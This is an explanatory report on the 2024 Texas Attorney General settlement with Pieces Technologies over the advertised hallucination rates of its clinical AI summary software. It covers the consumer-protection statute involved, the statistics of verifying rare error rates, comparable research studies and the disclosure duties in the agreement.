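# The 2024 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over AI hallucination rates

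## What did Pieces Technologies sell, and why could Texas act against its advertising?

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company that sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarized patients' records for staff. Pieces had advertised error rates as low as "<1 per 100,000". According to the Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024), those figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

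Texas acted under its Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act (DTPA), the state's general law against false, misleading or deceptive business practices. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but it accepted five years of disclosure duties. The two sides recorded their agreement in an assurance of voluntary compliance ("the assurance"), a negotiated document that goes to a court for approval and contains no admission of wrongdoing.

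### The software and its errors

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarized hospital patients' electronic records. Its main product was the "working summary", a clinical summary that the company's *Pieces AI solution integrated within Children's Health pediatric inpatient clinical operations* described as 100 words long, whatever the length of the stay or the complexity of the case. The software drafted it in real time and displayed it inside Epic, the record system the staff already used. A patient's record grows by the hour with notes from several professions, test results and medication changes, and the summary was meant to spare staff coming on shift from searching it for the few facts that mattered.

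By August 2023 doctors, nurses, care managers and administrators were using the summaries at shift handovers, on ward rounds and when planning discharges. Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a million summaries in the first seven months, for more than 72,000 patients in departments ranging from organ transplantation to labour and delivery. That is about fourteen summaries per patient, so staff were mostly reading accounts that the software rewrote repeatedly during a patient's stay.

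The same platform predicted when patients would go home and listed what might delay their discharge. *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024), the company's case study of one unnamed hospital, reports a success rate of 73.7% for discharges due that day or the next, against 20.5% for the hospital's manual process. Both percentages were "adjusted", but Pieces did not explain how in the case study, so its marketing of discharge predictions also included precise figures based on undefined terms.

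Pieces used large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, to write the summaries. Their sentences can be fluent and clinically plausible but have no basis in the patient's record. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning output from a generative AI system that is incorrect, misleading or unsupported by the source it received. Pieces had a programme called SafeRead for catching these errors, in which a second layer of AI and human clinicians checked the drafts.

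A hypothetical example shows how a hallucination can cause harm. A man takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. On Tuesday he bleeds from the stomach, so his doctor stops the drug and writes down why. On Wednesday the software drafts a summary that says "continues on blood thinner for irregular heartbeat". The doctor covering that night, who has never met him, finds no active order for the drug, assumes this is an oversight and orders it again. The line looks plausible because most patients with his condition do take a blood thinner, and only someone who read Tuesday's notes would catch the error.

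The product was meant to spare people the work of opening the original notes. Pieces said it saved each user between 30 minutes and two hours per shift, but in at least some of that time a reader of the full record might have noticed a discrepancy. Handovers are already a weak point in hospitals. *Texas healthcare AI firm picked by Amazon for global health project*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited a figure from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, that about 80 percent of serious medical errors involve miscommunication when patients pass from one provider to another. Pieces argued for its product by pointing to the weakness of existing practice, citing studies in which as many as 10 percent of patient records contained serious factual errors. Both figures describe hospitals in general, and neither measures how often an AI summary misled anyone or whether a ward with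 the software made fewer mistakes than one without it.

### From Parkland to 5.4 million summaries

Pieces grew out of research at Parkland, the public hospital of Dallas County. Its founder and chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, practised as an academic hospital physician for 13 years and was Parkland's associate chief of medicine, according to CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. At Parkland he studied whether software could use live clinical data to predict that a patient was about to get worse and alert staff in time. According to his account in MedCity News' *Founder of PCCI talks about path to Pieces Tech launch* (2016), that research moved in 2012 to a separate nonprofit, the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, and drew $45 million in grants. The company followed in March 2016. It first sold prediction and monitoring software for hospitals and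 case-management software for homeless shelters, food banks and similar groups, and added AI-generated summaries years later.

Sources differ on the year Pieces Technologies was founded. The company announced its official launch on 17 March 2016 and reported a first funding round of $21.6 million. Brown Alumni Magazine (2018) gives the founding year as 2016, while Robert Lavine, writing for the trade publication Global Venturing, gives 2015. Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems* gives 1994, which is almost certainly a mistake. The same article traces the company to Amarasingham's predictive models at Parkland, and he began that work only about ten years before the 2016 launch, according to MedCity News.

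Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (November 2023) listed Houston Methodist, Children's Health System, Texas Health Resources and Parkland among the company's users, and gave a running total of two million summaries. Ten months later the total was 5.4 million, which implies about 340,000 new summaries a month.

Nothing public links those four names to the "at least four major Texas hospitals" in the attorney general's announcement. Paxton's office named no hospital, and Pieces gave its four as examples of the systems it worked with. A health system may also run many hospitals, so the two counts may not refer to the same thing.

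On 10 September 2024, eight days before the settlement became public, Pieces Technologies (2024) announced a $25 million funding round. The round combined new equity with existing debt converted into shares, so the company received less than $25 million in new money. The investors included Children's Health, of Dallas, and OSF HealthCare, an Illinois system, both of which had also invested in the 2016 round. Children's Health was therefore both a customer and a part-owner, and probably knew the company better than an ordinary buyer. Pieces had already signed the assurance when it announced the round, and a representative later told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been transparent with its stakeholders about it.

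### What the statute forbids

The DTPA dates from 1973 and is part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Section 17.46 prohibits "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any kind of trade. It lists more than thirty examples, many of them aimed at particular abuses such as turning back odometers, holding bogus closing-down sales and misusing the word "notary" to mislead. Two general items fit an advertised accuracy figure well. They cover representing that goods or services have characteristics or benefits they do not have, and representing that they are of a particular standard or quality when they are of another.

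Neither item requires that the seller knew the claim was false, so Texas did not have to show that anyone at Pieces disbelieved the numbers. Other items on the list do require knowledge. For instance, a false statement about the need for a repair must be made "knowingly". When the state sues, it can also challenge deceptive practices that are not on the list. The Legislature directed courts in such suits to follow, where possible, federal courts' and the Federal Trade Commission's interpretations of the federal ban on deceptive practices.

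Section 17.47 sets out what the attorney general can seek. The office's consumer protection division may sue in the name of the state when it has reason to believe that someone is breaking the Act, has broken it or is about to, and when a suit would be in the public interest. It can ask for:

- an injunction, that is, a court order to stop the practice;
- a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation;
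- orders to compensate identifiable people for actual damages or to give back money or property.

A further penalty of up to $250,000 applies to schemes aimed at the money or property of consumers aged 65 or over, but it is unlikely to apply to software sold to hospitals.

In 2019 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the maximum penalty per violation from $20,000 to $10,000. Holt's *H.B. No. 3081* proposed restoring the higher figure in 2025, but the statute still read $10,000 in August 2026. The total penalty Pieces could have faced is hard to estimate because section 17.47 has no rule for counting violations. One violation for each of four hospitals would cap the penalty at $40,000, while counting every advertisement, or every time a customer saw one, would give a far larger sum. In setting the amount, a court must consider, among other things, the gravity of the conduct, the sum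 needed to deter a repetition and whether the defendant knew the practice was illegal.

The Act also helps explain why a case like this can end without a trial. The division must normally give a company at least seven days' notice of the alleged conduct before suing, and it can still sue a company that then stops the conduct. It can also demand documents and question people under oath before filing anything. Documents a company hands over in response to a formal demand generally stay within the attorney general's office unless the company consents or a court orders otherwise, though the office may use them in court.

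### Hospitals as consumers

All of this is consumer protection law, but Pieces' customers were hospitals. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health* refers to this in its title ("B2B" means business to business). The objection that a hospital is not a consumer has some force, but mainly against a different kind of lawsuit.

Section 17.50 lets a customer who has lost money sue the seller directly, but only if the customer is a "consumer." The definition includes partnerships and corporations, so a small clinic counts, but it excludes a business customer if its own assets, or those of an entity that owns or controls it, come to at least $25 million. A large private hospital system therefore could not use section 17.50 against Pieces. A public hospital might be able to, because the $25 million ceiling applies only to business customers, and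 the definition of those excludes the state and its subdivisions. Parkland, as a county institution, would probably qualify.

The state's own power to sue has no such limit. The word "consumer" does not appear in the general ban in section 17.46 or, except in the name of the consumer protection division, in the sentence of section 17.47 that lets the division sue for an injunction. "Trade and commerce" expressly includes advertising and extends to anything "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this state", which is wide enough to cover patients who never bought the software but whose doctors relied on it. The state also does not have to prove, as a private plaintiff would, that a hospital believed the figure and lost money as a result. On the plain wording, Texas could therefore act for the public even though the largest buyers could not sue under the same statute.

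Pieces could still have argued that its hospital contracts were too large for the Act to cover. Under section 17.49, "nothing in this subchapter" applies to a cause of action arising from a transaction in which the consumer pays more than $500,000. A similar exemption starts at $100,000 if there is a written contract and the customer had its own lawyer. A hospital system's software contract could well exceed either threshold. The Act's rules on waivers and compulsory mediation contain an explicit exception for suits by the attorney general, but these exemptions do not, and a defence lawyer would say that the Legislature left it out deliberately.

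However, both exemptions depend on how much "the consumer" paid, and both concern claims that arise from a contract or a transaction, which describes a buyer's lawsuit. The state's complaint was about advertising, and section 17.46 prohibits deceptive advertising whether or not a sale follows. The better reading therefore seems to be that the exemptions don't cover the state's claim. No court had to decide between the two readings, because the parties settled.

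### The sequence in 2024

On 4 June 2024 Paxton launched a team to enforce the state's privacy laws, but its remit extended beyond privacy. Paxton's statement, quoted by The Texas Tribune (2024), included companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" among the risks to Texans, and the law firm Baker Botts listed the DTPA among the statutes the team would enforce. The team belonged to the consumer protection division, which holds the powers in section 17.47. Another firm, Troutman Pepper (2024), inferred from the assurance that the team's leaders had been actively involved in the Pieces case.

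Pieces signed the assurance on 5 August, two months after the team's launch. The attorney general's announcement gives no start date for the inquiry, so it was either quick or under way before the team existed. On 21 August the state filed the assurance in the 191st District Court in Dallas County as case DC-24-13476. The DTPA requires an assurance to be filed either in the county where the company resides or does business or in Travis County, the seat of the state government, and makes it subject to the court's approval. Paxton's office announced the settlement on 18 September.

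The five-year term runs from the day the court approved the assurance. Neither the attorney general's announcement nor Fierce Healthcare's report gives that date, but the filing shows it was no earlier than 21 August 2024.

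## What did "less than 1 in 100,000" mean, and could it be checked?

Texas objected to two advertised figures, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported from the settlement. The two limits are equal, but a hospital could easily have taken them for separate results. If "critical" meant something worse than "severe", critical errors should have been rarer, and if the two words meant the same thing, Pieces was advertising one result twice.

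### From 0.1% to 0.001%

Pieces Technologies (2023) made an earlier version of the claim on 9 August 2023, when it announced its first million summaries. A bullet point near the top of the release gave "a very low hallucination rate of <.001", and the text underneath gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The numbers agree, since .001 as a proportion is 0.1%, but the bullet left out "severe". Someone who read only the bullet would have thought the rate covered every hallucination, however trivial.

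On 14 November, Pieces Technologies reported an "observed severe hallucination rate of less than 0.001%", a hundred times lower than the earlier figure. Dallas Innovates repeated the new figure, again giving only the percentage.

The public record does not show what caused the drop. The software may have improved; Amarasingham, the chief executive, said in August that the error rate was "improving rapidly". The August figure may have been a loose upper bound, since a true rate of 0.0005% is also "less than 0.1%". Or Pieces may have changed what it counted or how it counted. A slip is also possible, because adding a percent sign to the figure in the August bullet gives the November figure. But Pieces also wrote the rate out as "<1 per 100,000" and stood by it in 2024, so an unnoticed slip seems less likely.

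Pieces had just passed two million summaries in November, so a rate below 0.001% across all of them would mean fewer than 20 severe errors. A rate close to the August ceiling would have produced nearly 1,000 in the first million alone. Improvement could therefore explain a drop that large only if the November figure excluded the older summaries.

### How Pieces looked for errors

Pieces tied its figures to its SafeRead programme. It said in both 2023 releases that it guaranteed low rates by contract, and added in November that SafeRead "audited" them. Notes to a podcast interview with Amarasingham, Carewe's *Ep 18* (2024), mention the same "hallucination guarantee" and an "adversarial AI", a second model that checks the first one's output for faults.

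After the settlement a company spokesperson described the review process to Healthcare Dive in more detail:

1. The system selects clinical summaries at random for review.
2. The adversarial AI compares them with evidence from the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination.
3. A physician reviews each flagged summary and assesses the suspected hallucination.
4. The physician corrects any severe hallucination and comments on the changes.

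Suppose a doctor stopped a patient's blood thinner on Tuesday, but Wednesday's summary says he is still taking it. A good screen would detect that Tuesday's note contradicts the summary and send the case to a physician. A weaker one might look for notes that support the summary and let the error through because a week of notes mention the blood thinner.

Random selection is a sound way to measure an error rate, because the sample resembles the whole. It is less effective at protecting patients, because nobody corrects errors in the summaries the system did not pick. If the spokesperson gave the steps in the right order, the adversarial AI screened only the sample, but the podcast notes could also describe a screen that ran on every summary.

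Staff almost certainly read most summaries before any physician at Pieces could have checked them. The software wrote summaries in real time, and by 2024 it was producing about 11,000 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would have taken physicians more than 360 hours every day. The releases and the spokesperson's account do not make clear whether the software held back a flagged summary until the physician had finished reviewing it.

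The rate depends on whether Pieces counted errors before or after reviewers corrected them. If a doctor reads a wrong summary at 2 a.m. and a reviewer corrects it at 9 a.m., only a count made before correction would include that error. The word "observed" suggests that Pieces counted the errors its reviewers found, but that is an inference from one word. Neither count directly measures how often hospital staff read an uncorrected error, which a hospital would most want to know.

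Other sellers of AI documentation software have published more about their terms. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* opens with definitions, including one of a "major" error, and describes correcting drafts before clinicians see them. These details give a buyer something to test, though they don't mean Abridge's product is more accurate.

### What counted as severe, and per what?

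A count of severe errors depends on which errors are considered severe. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes software that summarizes a consultation and wrongly reports vomiting. The error could lead to the wrong care if the summary says the patient vomited, but it probably changes nothing if the summary says the patient's wife did. Both are hallucinations, and a company could reasonably leave the second out of a "severe" rate.

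Many cases are harder to grade. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of feedback from ten physicians, reports an AI summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) as "severe" when it was "moderate". The summary named the right condition and got only one word wrong, but that mistake could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

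Reviewers can learn to grade such errors fairly consistently. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to score 36 AI-written discharge summaries, based on the records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. The reviewers used five-point scales for how serious an error was and how easily a reader would detect it. Their agreement improved between two rounds and was "good" for both scores by the end. Reaching that level took a written scale and some practice. When the rate is very low, even a few disagreements can change it substantially. If reviewers had found 20 severe errors in two million summaries, regrading ten borderline ones as moderate would have halved the rate.

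Pieces argued that no industry-wide standard existed for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries, and that it had spent several years building its own system. That is a fair defense of using its own labels, but without a standard, buyers needed Pieces' definition to know what "severe" meant. Neither 2023 release defines the word. Hospitals may have received a definition with the contractual guarantee, in which case they knew more than readers of Pieces' advertising did.

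Pieces seems to have counted errors per summary, since Amarasingham said in August 2023 that the company was on track for less than one severe error "in 1 million summaries generated". The rate per patient would be higher. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, so a rate of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 severe errors, or one for every 72 patients. A rate of 0.001% would allow up to ten, or one for every 7,200 patients. If Pieces had instead counted sentences, with perhaps five in each 100-word summary, 1 in 100,000 sentences would mean 1 in 20,000 summaries.

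The difference in units also weakens Pieces's comparison with the 10% error figure for existing patient records. A complete record has far more room for mistakes than a 100-word summary, so a smaller share of summaries would contain an error even if the software made mistakes at the same rate per sentence.

### How many summaries would someone have to check?

Measuring a rare error rate takes a large sample. Suppose the true rate is 1 severe error in 100,000 summaries and a physician checks *n* randomly chosen summaries. The chance of finding no severe errors is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. For 100,000 summaries that is about 37%, so finding none would be weak evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance falls to 5% at roughly 300,000 summaries. Someone who checks that many and finds no severe errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

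By the same reasoning, the number of clean summaries required is roughly three divided by the rate. That is about 3,000 for the August 2023 figure of 0.1% and 300,000 for the November figure. Amarasingham's target of one in a million would have required three million, three times as many as the software had written when he announced the target.

These figures are minimums because they assume reviewers find no severe errors. A product with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, would still have about a 78% chance of producing at least one severe error in 300,000 summaries. If reviewers found one error, the sample would have to grow to about 474,000 to support the same claim.

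Pieces had enough summaries for such a test, since 300,000 is less than a month's output at the 2024 pace. The obstacle was the time physicians would need to check them. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one doctor, and two minutes is probably too short to compare a summary with the notes from a long hospital stay.

An automated screen makes the job affordable, since physicians read only the summaries it flags. The result then depends on how many severe errors the screen catches:

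true rate = observed rate ÷ share of severe errors caught

The true error rate is twice the observed rate if the screen misses half the errors, and ten times the observed rate if it catches only one in ten. A screen that misses half the errors also makes a test with no findings weaker evidence. Finding no errors in 300,000 summaries is then only as informative as finding none in 150,000 with a perfect screen, so the test needs 600,000 summaries.

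*CARE*, a 2026 paper on an automated safety layer for medical summaries, reports that its system caught 83–95% of the labelled hallucinations in five collections of medical texts. Correcting for the hallucinations that such a screen missed would raise an observed rate by only 5–20%. But the system also flagged 8–24% of all sentences. On the collection of hospital-course summaries, which resemble Pieces' product most closely, it flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per document. A company that sent every such flag to a physician would need physicians to check most of its summaries. Pieces looked only for severe hallucinations, so it could have set its screen to flag far fewer sentences, but screens that flag fewer sentences usually miss more hallucinations.

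Pieces could have estimated how many errors the screen missed in either of two ways. Physicians could read a random sample of summaries that the screen had passed, though with errors this rare the sample would again have to be enormous. Or the company could plant known errors in summaries and count how many the screen flagged. Planting errors takes much less work, but the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

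The choice of denominator could also distort the figure. Suppose Pieces had screened 540,000 of its 5.4 million summaries and confirmed 50 severe errors. The rate among screened summaries would be about 9 per 100,000. Dividing by all 5.4 million instead would give 0.9 per 100,000, just under the advertised ceiling, even though nine-tenths of the summaries were unscreened. Nothing indicates that Pieces included unscreened summaries in its denominator, but the word "observed" would fit either method.

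A rate of 0.001% would mean 54 severe errors across the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces Technologies reported in September 2024, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 5,400. If the 0.001% rate came from a screen that missed half the errors, the true count would be 108.

### What have researchers measured in other systems?

The studies below checked AI-written documents similar to those Pieces' software produces, and their results show how much a measured error rate depends on the method. None of them tested Pieces' software, so they cannot show that its rate was wrong.

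Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, ran 18 experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4, each using transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. Two clinicians compared every sentence of every note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

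The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%, and graded 84 of them (44%) as major. Those sentences came from 450 notes, about 29 to a note, and the same errors give very different rates when divided by notes:

| Hallucinated sentences | Per 100 sentences | Per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| All (191) | 1.47 | 42.4 |
| Major (84) | 0.65 | 18.7 |

A vendor with these results could truthfully advertise a major hallucination rate of "under 1%", while a hospital would find about 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes. Some notes may have contained several, so the share of notes affected could be below 19%.

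The reviewers also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45%), and graded 286 of these omissions as major. A hallucination rate, even an accurate one, does not include omissions. The omission and hallucination percentages have different denominators, but the counts come from the same notes, and major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

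The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups and does not describe any one product. When the model had to extract a list of facts before writing, its 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes each. Even one in 25 is thousands of times the rate Pieces advertised, but 25 notes are far too few to establish a low rate. If they contained no errors at all, they would support only a claim of less than about 11%. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose own product had used the study's baseline prompts. They therefore had an interest in showing that better prompts could make such notes safe, but they published their counts and prompts for others to examine.

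Stanford researchers built a more recent tool, MedAgentBrief, and ran it for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Each morning the unit's 11 physicians received emailed drafts of discharge summaries, which they could use, edit or ignore. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm if left unedited and that one was likely to cause moderate harm, and they reported no severe harm.

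The 2% rate counts hallucinations that remained after screening. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) explains that the tool drafted each summary, refined it and then checked it for hallucinations before a physician saw it. Stanford also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. If any incorrect statement counted as a hallucination, many of the 20 inaccuracies would be included, and the rate could be as high as 22%.

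The physicians also did not review a random sample. They had used 88 of the 100 summaries, though they used the tool's text in only 57% of discharges, so they had probably rejected some of the worst drafts without filling in a form. The pilot was also not designed to detect events as rare as Pieces claimed. Finding no severe harm in 100 summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is 3,000 times the claimed rate.

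One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk, which shows how unstable such grades are. The summary correctly reported that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Stanford kept the tool in routine use after the pilot and switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its record-system supplier.

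In Pieces' August 2023 release, Nicholas Desai, the chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land, also said that clinicians had made a low percentage of edits to the summaries. But an editing rate cannot substitute for a hallucination rate. Few edits might mean few errors, or they might mean that busy staff did not check. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of 100 hospital admissions, physicians revised accounts of patients' stays to a set standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written, yet the AI-written accounts contained more made-up statements.

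Users' impressions are even less reliable. Stanford's physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three minutes.

### What Texas examined

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the state's investigation included an interview and "extensive" written material on the company's system for classifying hallucinations, the rates it reported, and the evidence and calculations behind them. The attorney general's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated.

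An investigator with those papers could have found flaws without opening a patient's record, such as a sample too small for the claim, a screen that nobody had tested, or a definition of "severe" that left out errors most doctors would include. Any of these could justify calling the figures "likely inaccurate", as Paxton's office did, but none would reveal the true rate. The public record contains no measurement by Texas of how often the software erred, and Pieces maintained that its figure was accurate. The assurance did not settle which side was right, but it required Pieces to disclose its definitions and methods if it advertised such figures again.

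## What does the agreement require, and why did the two sides describe it differently?

Paragraphs 17 to 21 of the assurance list what Pieces had to do, and paragraph 16 limits these obligations to five years. Only paragraph 17 deals specifically with advertised figures such as the hallucination rate. The others are broader and include risks to patients, although Pieces later argued that the agreement had nothing to do with safety.

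### Paragraph 17: advertised figures

If Pieces advertises its generative AI with a metric, benchmark or similar measurement, it must disclose what the metric means and "the method, procedure, or any other process used by Pieces to calculate" it, as quoted in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). Both disclosures must be "clear and conspicuous". Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, explains that this means easy to notice and easy for an ordinary person to understand, so a footnote full of statistical terms would probably fail.

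Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor to measure how the product performs, and then keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024) and Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, describe this choice correctly, while Law360 and Rangel mention only the disclosures. A company that chose the audit could advertise a number without publishing its definition, and a hospital buying the product would have to trust the auditor because it could not examine the method.

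Paragraph 17 applies only when Pieces advertises a figure, so the company could also comply by removing numbers from its marketing. It also sets no standard for the figure, such as a minimum sample size or an agreed meaning of "severe". Pieces could define a severe hallucination as one likely to kill the patient and print that definition beside a very low rate. A hospital that read the definition would at least know that the rate excluded less serious hallucinations.

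The paragraph may also not cover some of Pieces' other statistics. According to Goodwin, it applies to measurements of generative AI products. Pieces could argue that its success rates for predicting discharges, which it "adjusted" in some unexplained way, measure forecasts of when patients will leave and not generative AI.

### What a compliant claim might look like

The version of Pieces' claim below would probably satisfy paragraph 17. It uses the rate Pieces advertised and the review steps its spokesperson described to Healthcare Dive. Italics mark invented details.

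> **Severe hallucination rate: below 1 per 100,000** *clinical summaries*
>
> *A severe hallucination is a statement that the patient's record does not support and that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. A summary with several such statements counts once.*
>
> We select summaries at random. A second AI system compares them with the medical record, and a physician reviews every summary it flags. *We count errors before we correct them.*
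>
> *Between January and June 2024 we selected 800,000 of 2 million summaries. The system flagged 8,000 of them, and physicians found severe hallucinations in two. When we planted 200 severe errors to test the system, it caught 180.*

The invented definition adapts the test for a "major" error that Asgari and colleagues used in their study of consultation notes. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a separate study at a 290-bed hospital in Japan, used the same test and reports 19 hallucinations, ten major and nine minor. A company with those results could cut its advertised rate nearly in half by counting only the major ones.

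Two bad summaries in 800,000 is a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. The AI system caught 90% of the planted errors, so the best estimate of the true rate is slightly higher, about 0.28. With only two findings, chance adds more uncertainty than the missed errors do. Even if reviewers could expect to find 6.3 bad summaries in a sample this size, they would find two or fewer about 5% of the time. Dividing 6.3 by 720,000, which is 90% of the sample, gives an upper limit of roughly 0.9 per 100,000. That is just low enough to support the headline rate if the planted errors resembled real ones.

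Pieces might not need to disclose all of this. Paragraph 17 clearly requires the definition and the review steps, and the unit and timing of the count are probably part of the method too. But a duty to disclose how Pieces calculated a rate does not clearly cover the sample size, which appears in the last paragraph of the example, and it certainly does not require Pieces to test its screen. Without that last paragraph, though, a hospital could not tell whether the rate came from 800 summaries or 800,000.

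### Paragraphs 18 and 19: other claims and risks

Paragraph 18 prohibits false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the products, including claims about their accuracy, reliability, testing methods, monitoring, metric definitions and training data. The DTPA already prohibited much of this. The word "unsubstantiated" makes the duty easier to enforce, because Texas could object to a claim Pieces had no evidence for without first proving it false. Pieces would therefore need something like the sample and the screen test in the example above, even if it never published them.

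The Federal Trade Commission takes a similar view of unsupported claims. In guidance cited by Law360, it says that claims about AI may be deceptive if they lack scientific support or hold only for certain users or under certain conditions.

The same paragraph requires Pieces to disclose financial or similar arrangements with people who endorse or help to market its products. Texas did not allege in the filing that Pieces had hidden any such ties. The duty could still matter because Children's Health was both a customer and an investor. If a Children's Health executive praised the software in an advertisement, Pieces would have to consider whether to mention the investment.

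Paragraph 19 is the broadest of the three, because it applies whether or not Pieces advertises anything. The company must give every current and future customer documents that explain:

- the types of data or models behind the product;
- what the product is for and how to use it;
- its known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients and to healthcare providers;
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely;
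- whatever else a customer needs to understand the output and monitor it for errors.

The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* gives the fullest published account of these items. The phrase "reasonably knowable" meant that Pieces could not leave out a risk merely because nobody at the company had looked for it.

In the blood-thinner example, a useful document would warn that a summary may list a stopped drug as current, and tell staff to check the notes before ordering it again. A hospital could act on that warning without knowing the hallucination rate. But the document goes to the hospital as the customer, so the doctor on the night shift benefits only if the hospital passes the warning on.

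### Monitoring and the five-year term

Paragraph 20 requires Pieces to distribute the assurance within the company, and Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must tell its directors and employees about it. The assurance also binds successors, which became relevant when Smarter Technologies (2025) announced that it had bought Pieces. Paragraph 21 lets the state demand information about compliance, which Pieces must supply under oath. Oversight therefore depends on Texas asking the right questions, though a false answer would be riskier for the company than a false claim in a brochure.

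Pieces must answer such demands until five years after the assurance takes effect, when paragraph 16 ends all of it, including the monitoring. Law360 wrongly reported that Pieces must answer them "for an indefinite period". The mistake probably came from reading the monitoring paragraph on its own. Rangel correctly told clients that the requirements would run through 2029.

Pieces may ask the attorney general's office to rescind the assurance after one year, but the office decides whether to do so. Pieces described the five-year limit as "not the norm" in its statement to The HIPAA Journal. Section 17.58 of the DTPA, which governs these agreements, sets no time limit. Without paragraph 16, the duties could have continued until the parties agreed to end them or a court voided them, so the limit was a real concession to Pieces, whether or not it was unusual.

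### What each side gave up, and what a breach would mean

The agreement has no financial terms, so Pieces paid nothing. Privacy World (2024) contrasted this with the penalties of up to $10,000 per violation that the DTPA allows. Texas could also have asked Pieces to repay the hospitals, because section 17.58 lets the state make repayment a condition of accepting an assurance. In return for Pieces' promises, the state released its claims over the advertised metrics, which removed the threat of a lawsuit over the 2023 figures without a trial or an admission.

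Texas law leaves room for two accounts of the same agreement. Section 17.58 allows the state to accept an assurance about a practice "which violates" the Act, but provides that the assurance is not an admission of any violation. Texas could therefore keep treating the advertising as unlawful, and Pieces could keep denying that it was, without either contradicting the document they had signed.

If Pieces later breached the agreement, section 17.58 would treat the breach as "prima facie evidence" that the company had violated the DTPA, which is enough to prove a violation unless Pieces rebuts it. Suppose Pieces and a competitor both advertised their summaries as "99.9% accurate" without explaining the figure. Texas would have to show that the competitor's advertisement was false, misleading or deceptive, but in a case against Pieces it could start by pointing to the company's failure to define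 the figure, and Pieces would then have to produce evidence that it had not broken the law.

Texas would still have to sue before it could collect anything. It could then ask for an injunction and the usual civil penalties. Justia's *Section 17.47. Restraining Orders* (2025) sets a separate penalty of up to $50,000 for anyone who violates an injunction. An assurance is not an injunction under that section, so the $50,000 limit probably would not protect Pieces.

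The scope of the state's release is less certain. Section 17.58 provides that matters closed by an assurance "may be reopened at any time", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to give up claims. The release probably prevents Texas from seeking penalties for the old figures as long as Pieces complies with the agreement, and it would not cover new advertising. If Pieces seriously breached the agreement, a court might have to decide what happens to the released claims.

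The release does not bind hospitals. Section 17.58 of the DTPA preserves individual rights to sue, so a public hospital that qualified as a consumer could still have brought its own case. It would have had two years to do so, counted from the deceptive act or from when it should have discovered the act. For a hospital that first learned of the problem from the attorney general's announcement, that period ended in September 2026.

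### The press release and the filing

Both parties had to accept the wording of the assurance. Paxton's office wrote its press release of 18 September alone, and the two texts differ on several points:

| Subject | Press release | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised rates | "Likely inaccurate" | Claims that "may have violated" the DTPA, which Pieces denied |
| Danger | Deceptive claims put "the public interest at risk" | No allegation about safety |
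| Future claims | Pieces will "accurately disclose" how accurate its products are | Pieces must explain any metric it advertises, or rely on an audit |
| Hospital staff | Pieces will ensure that staff understand how far to rely on the product | Pieces must give customers documents on uses, limits and risks |

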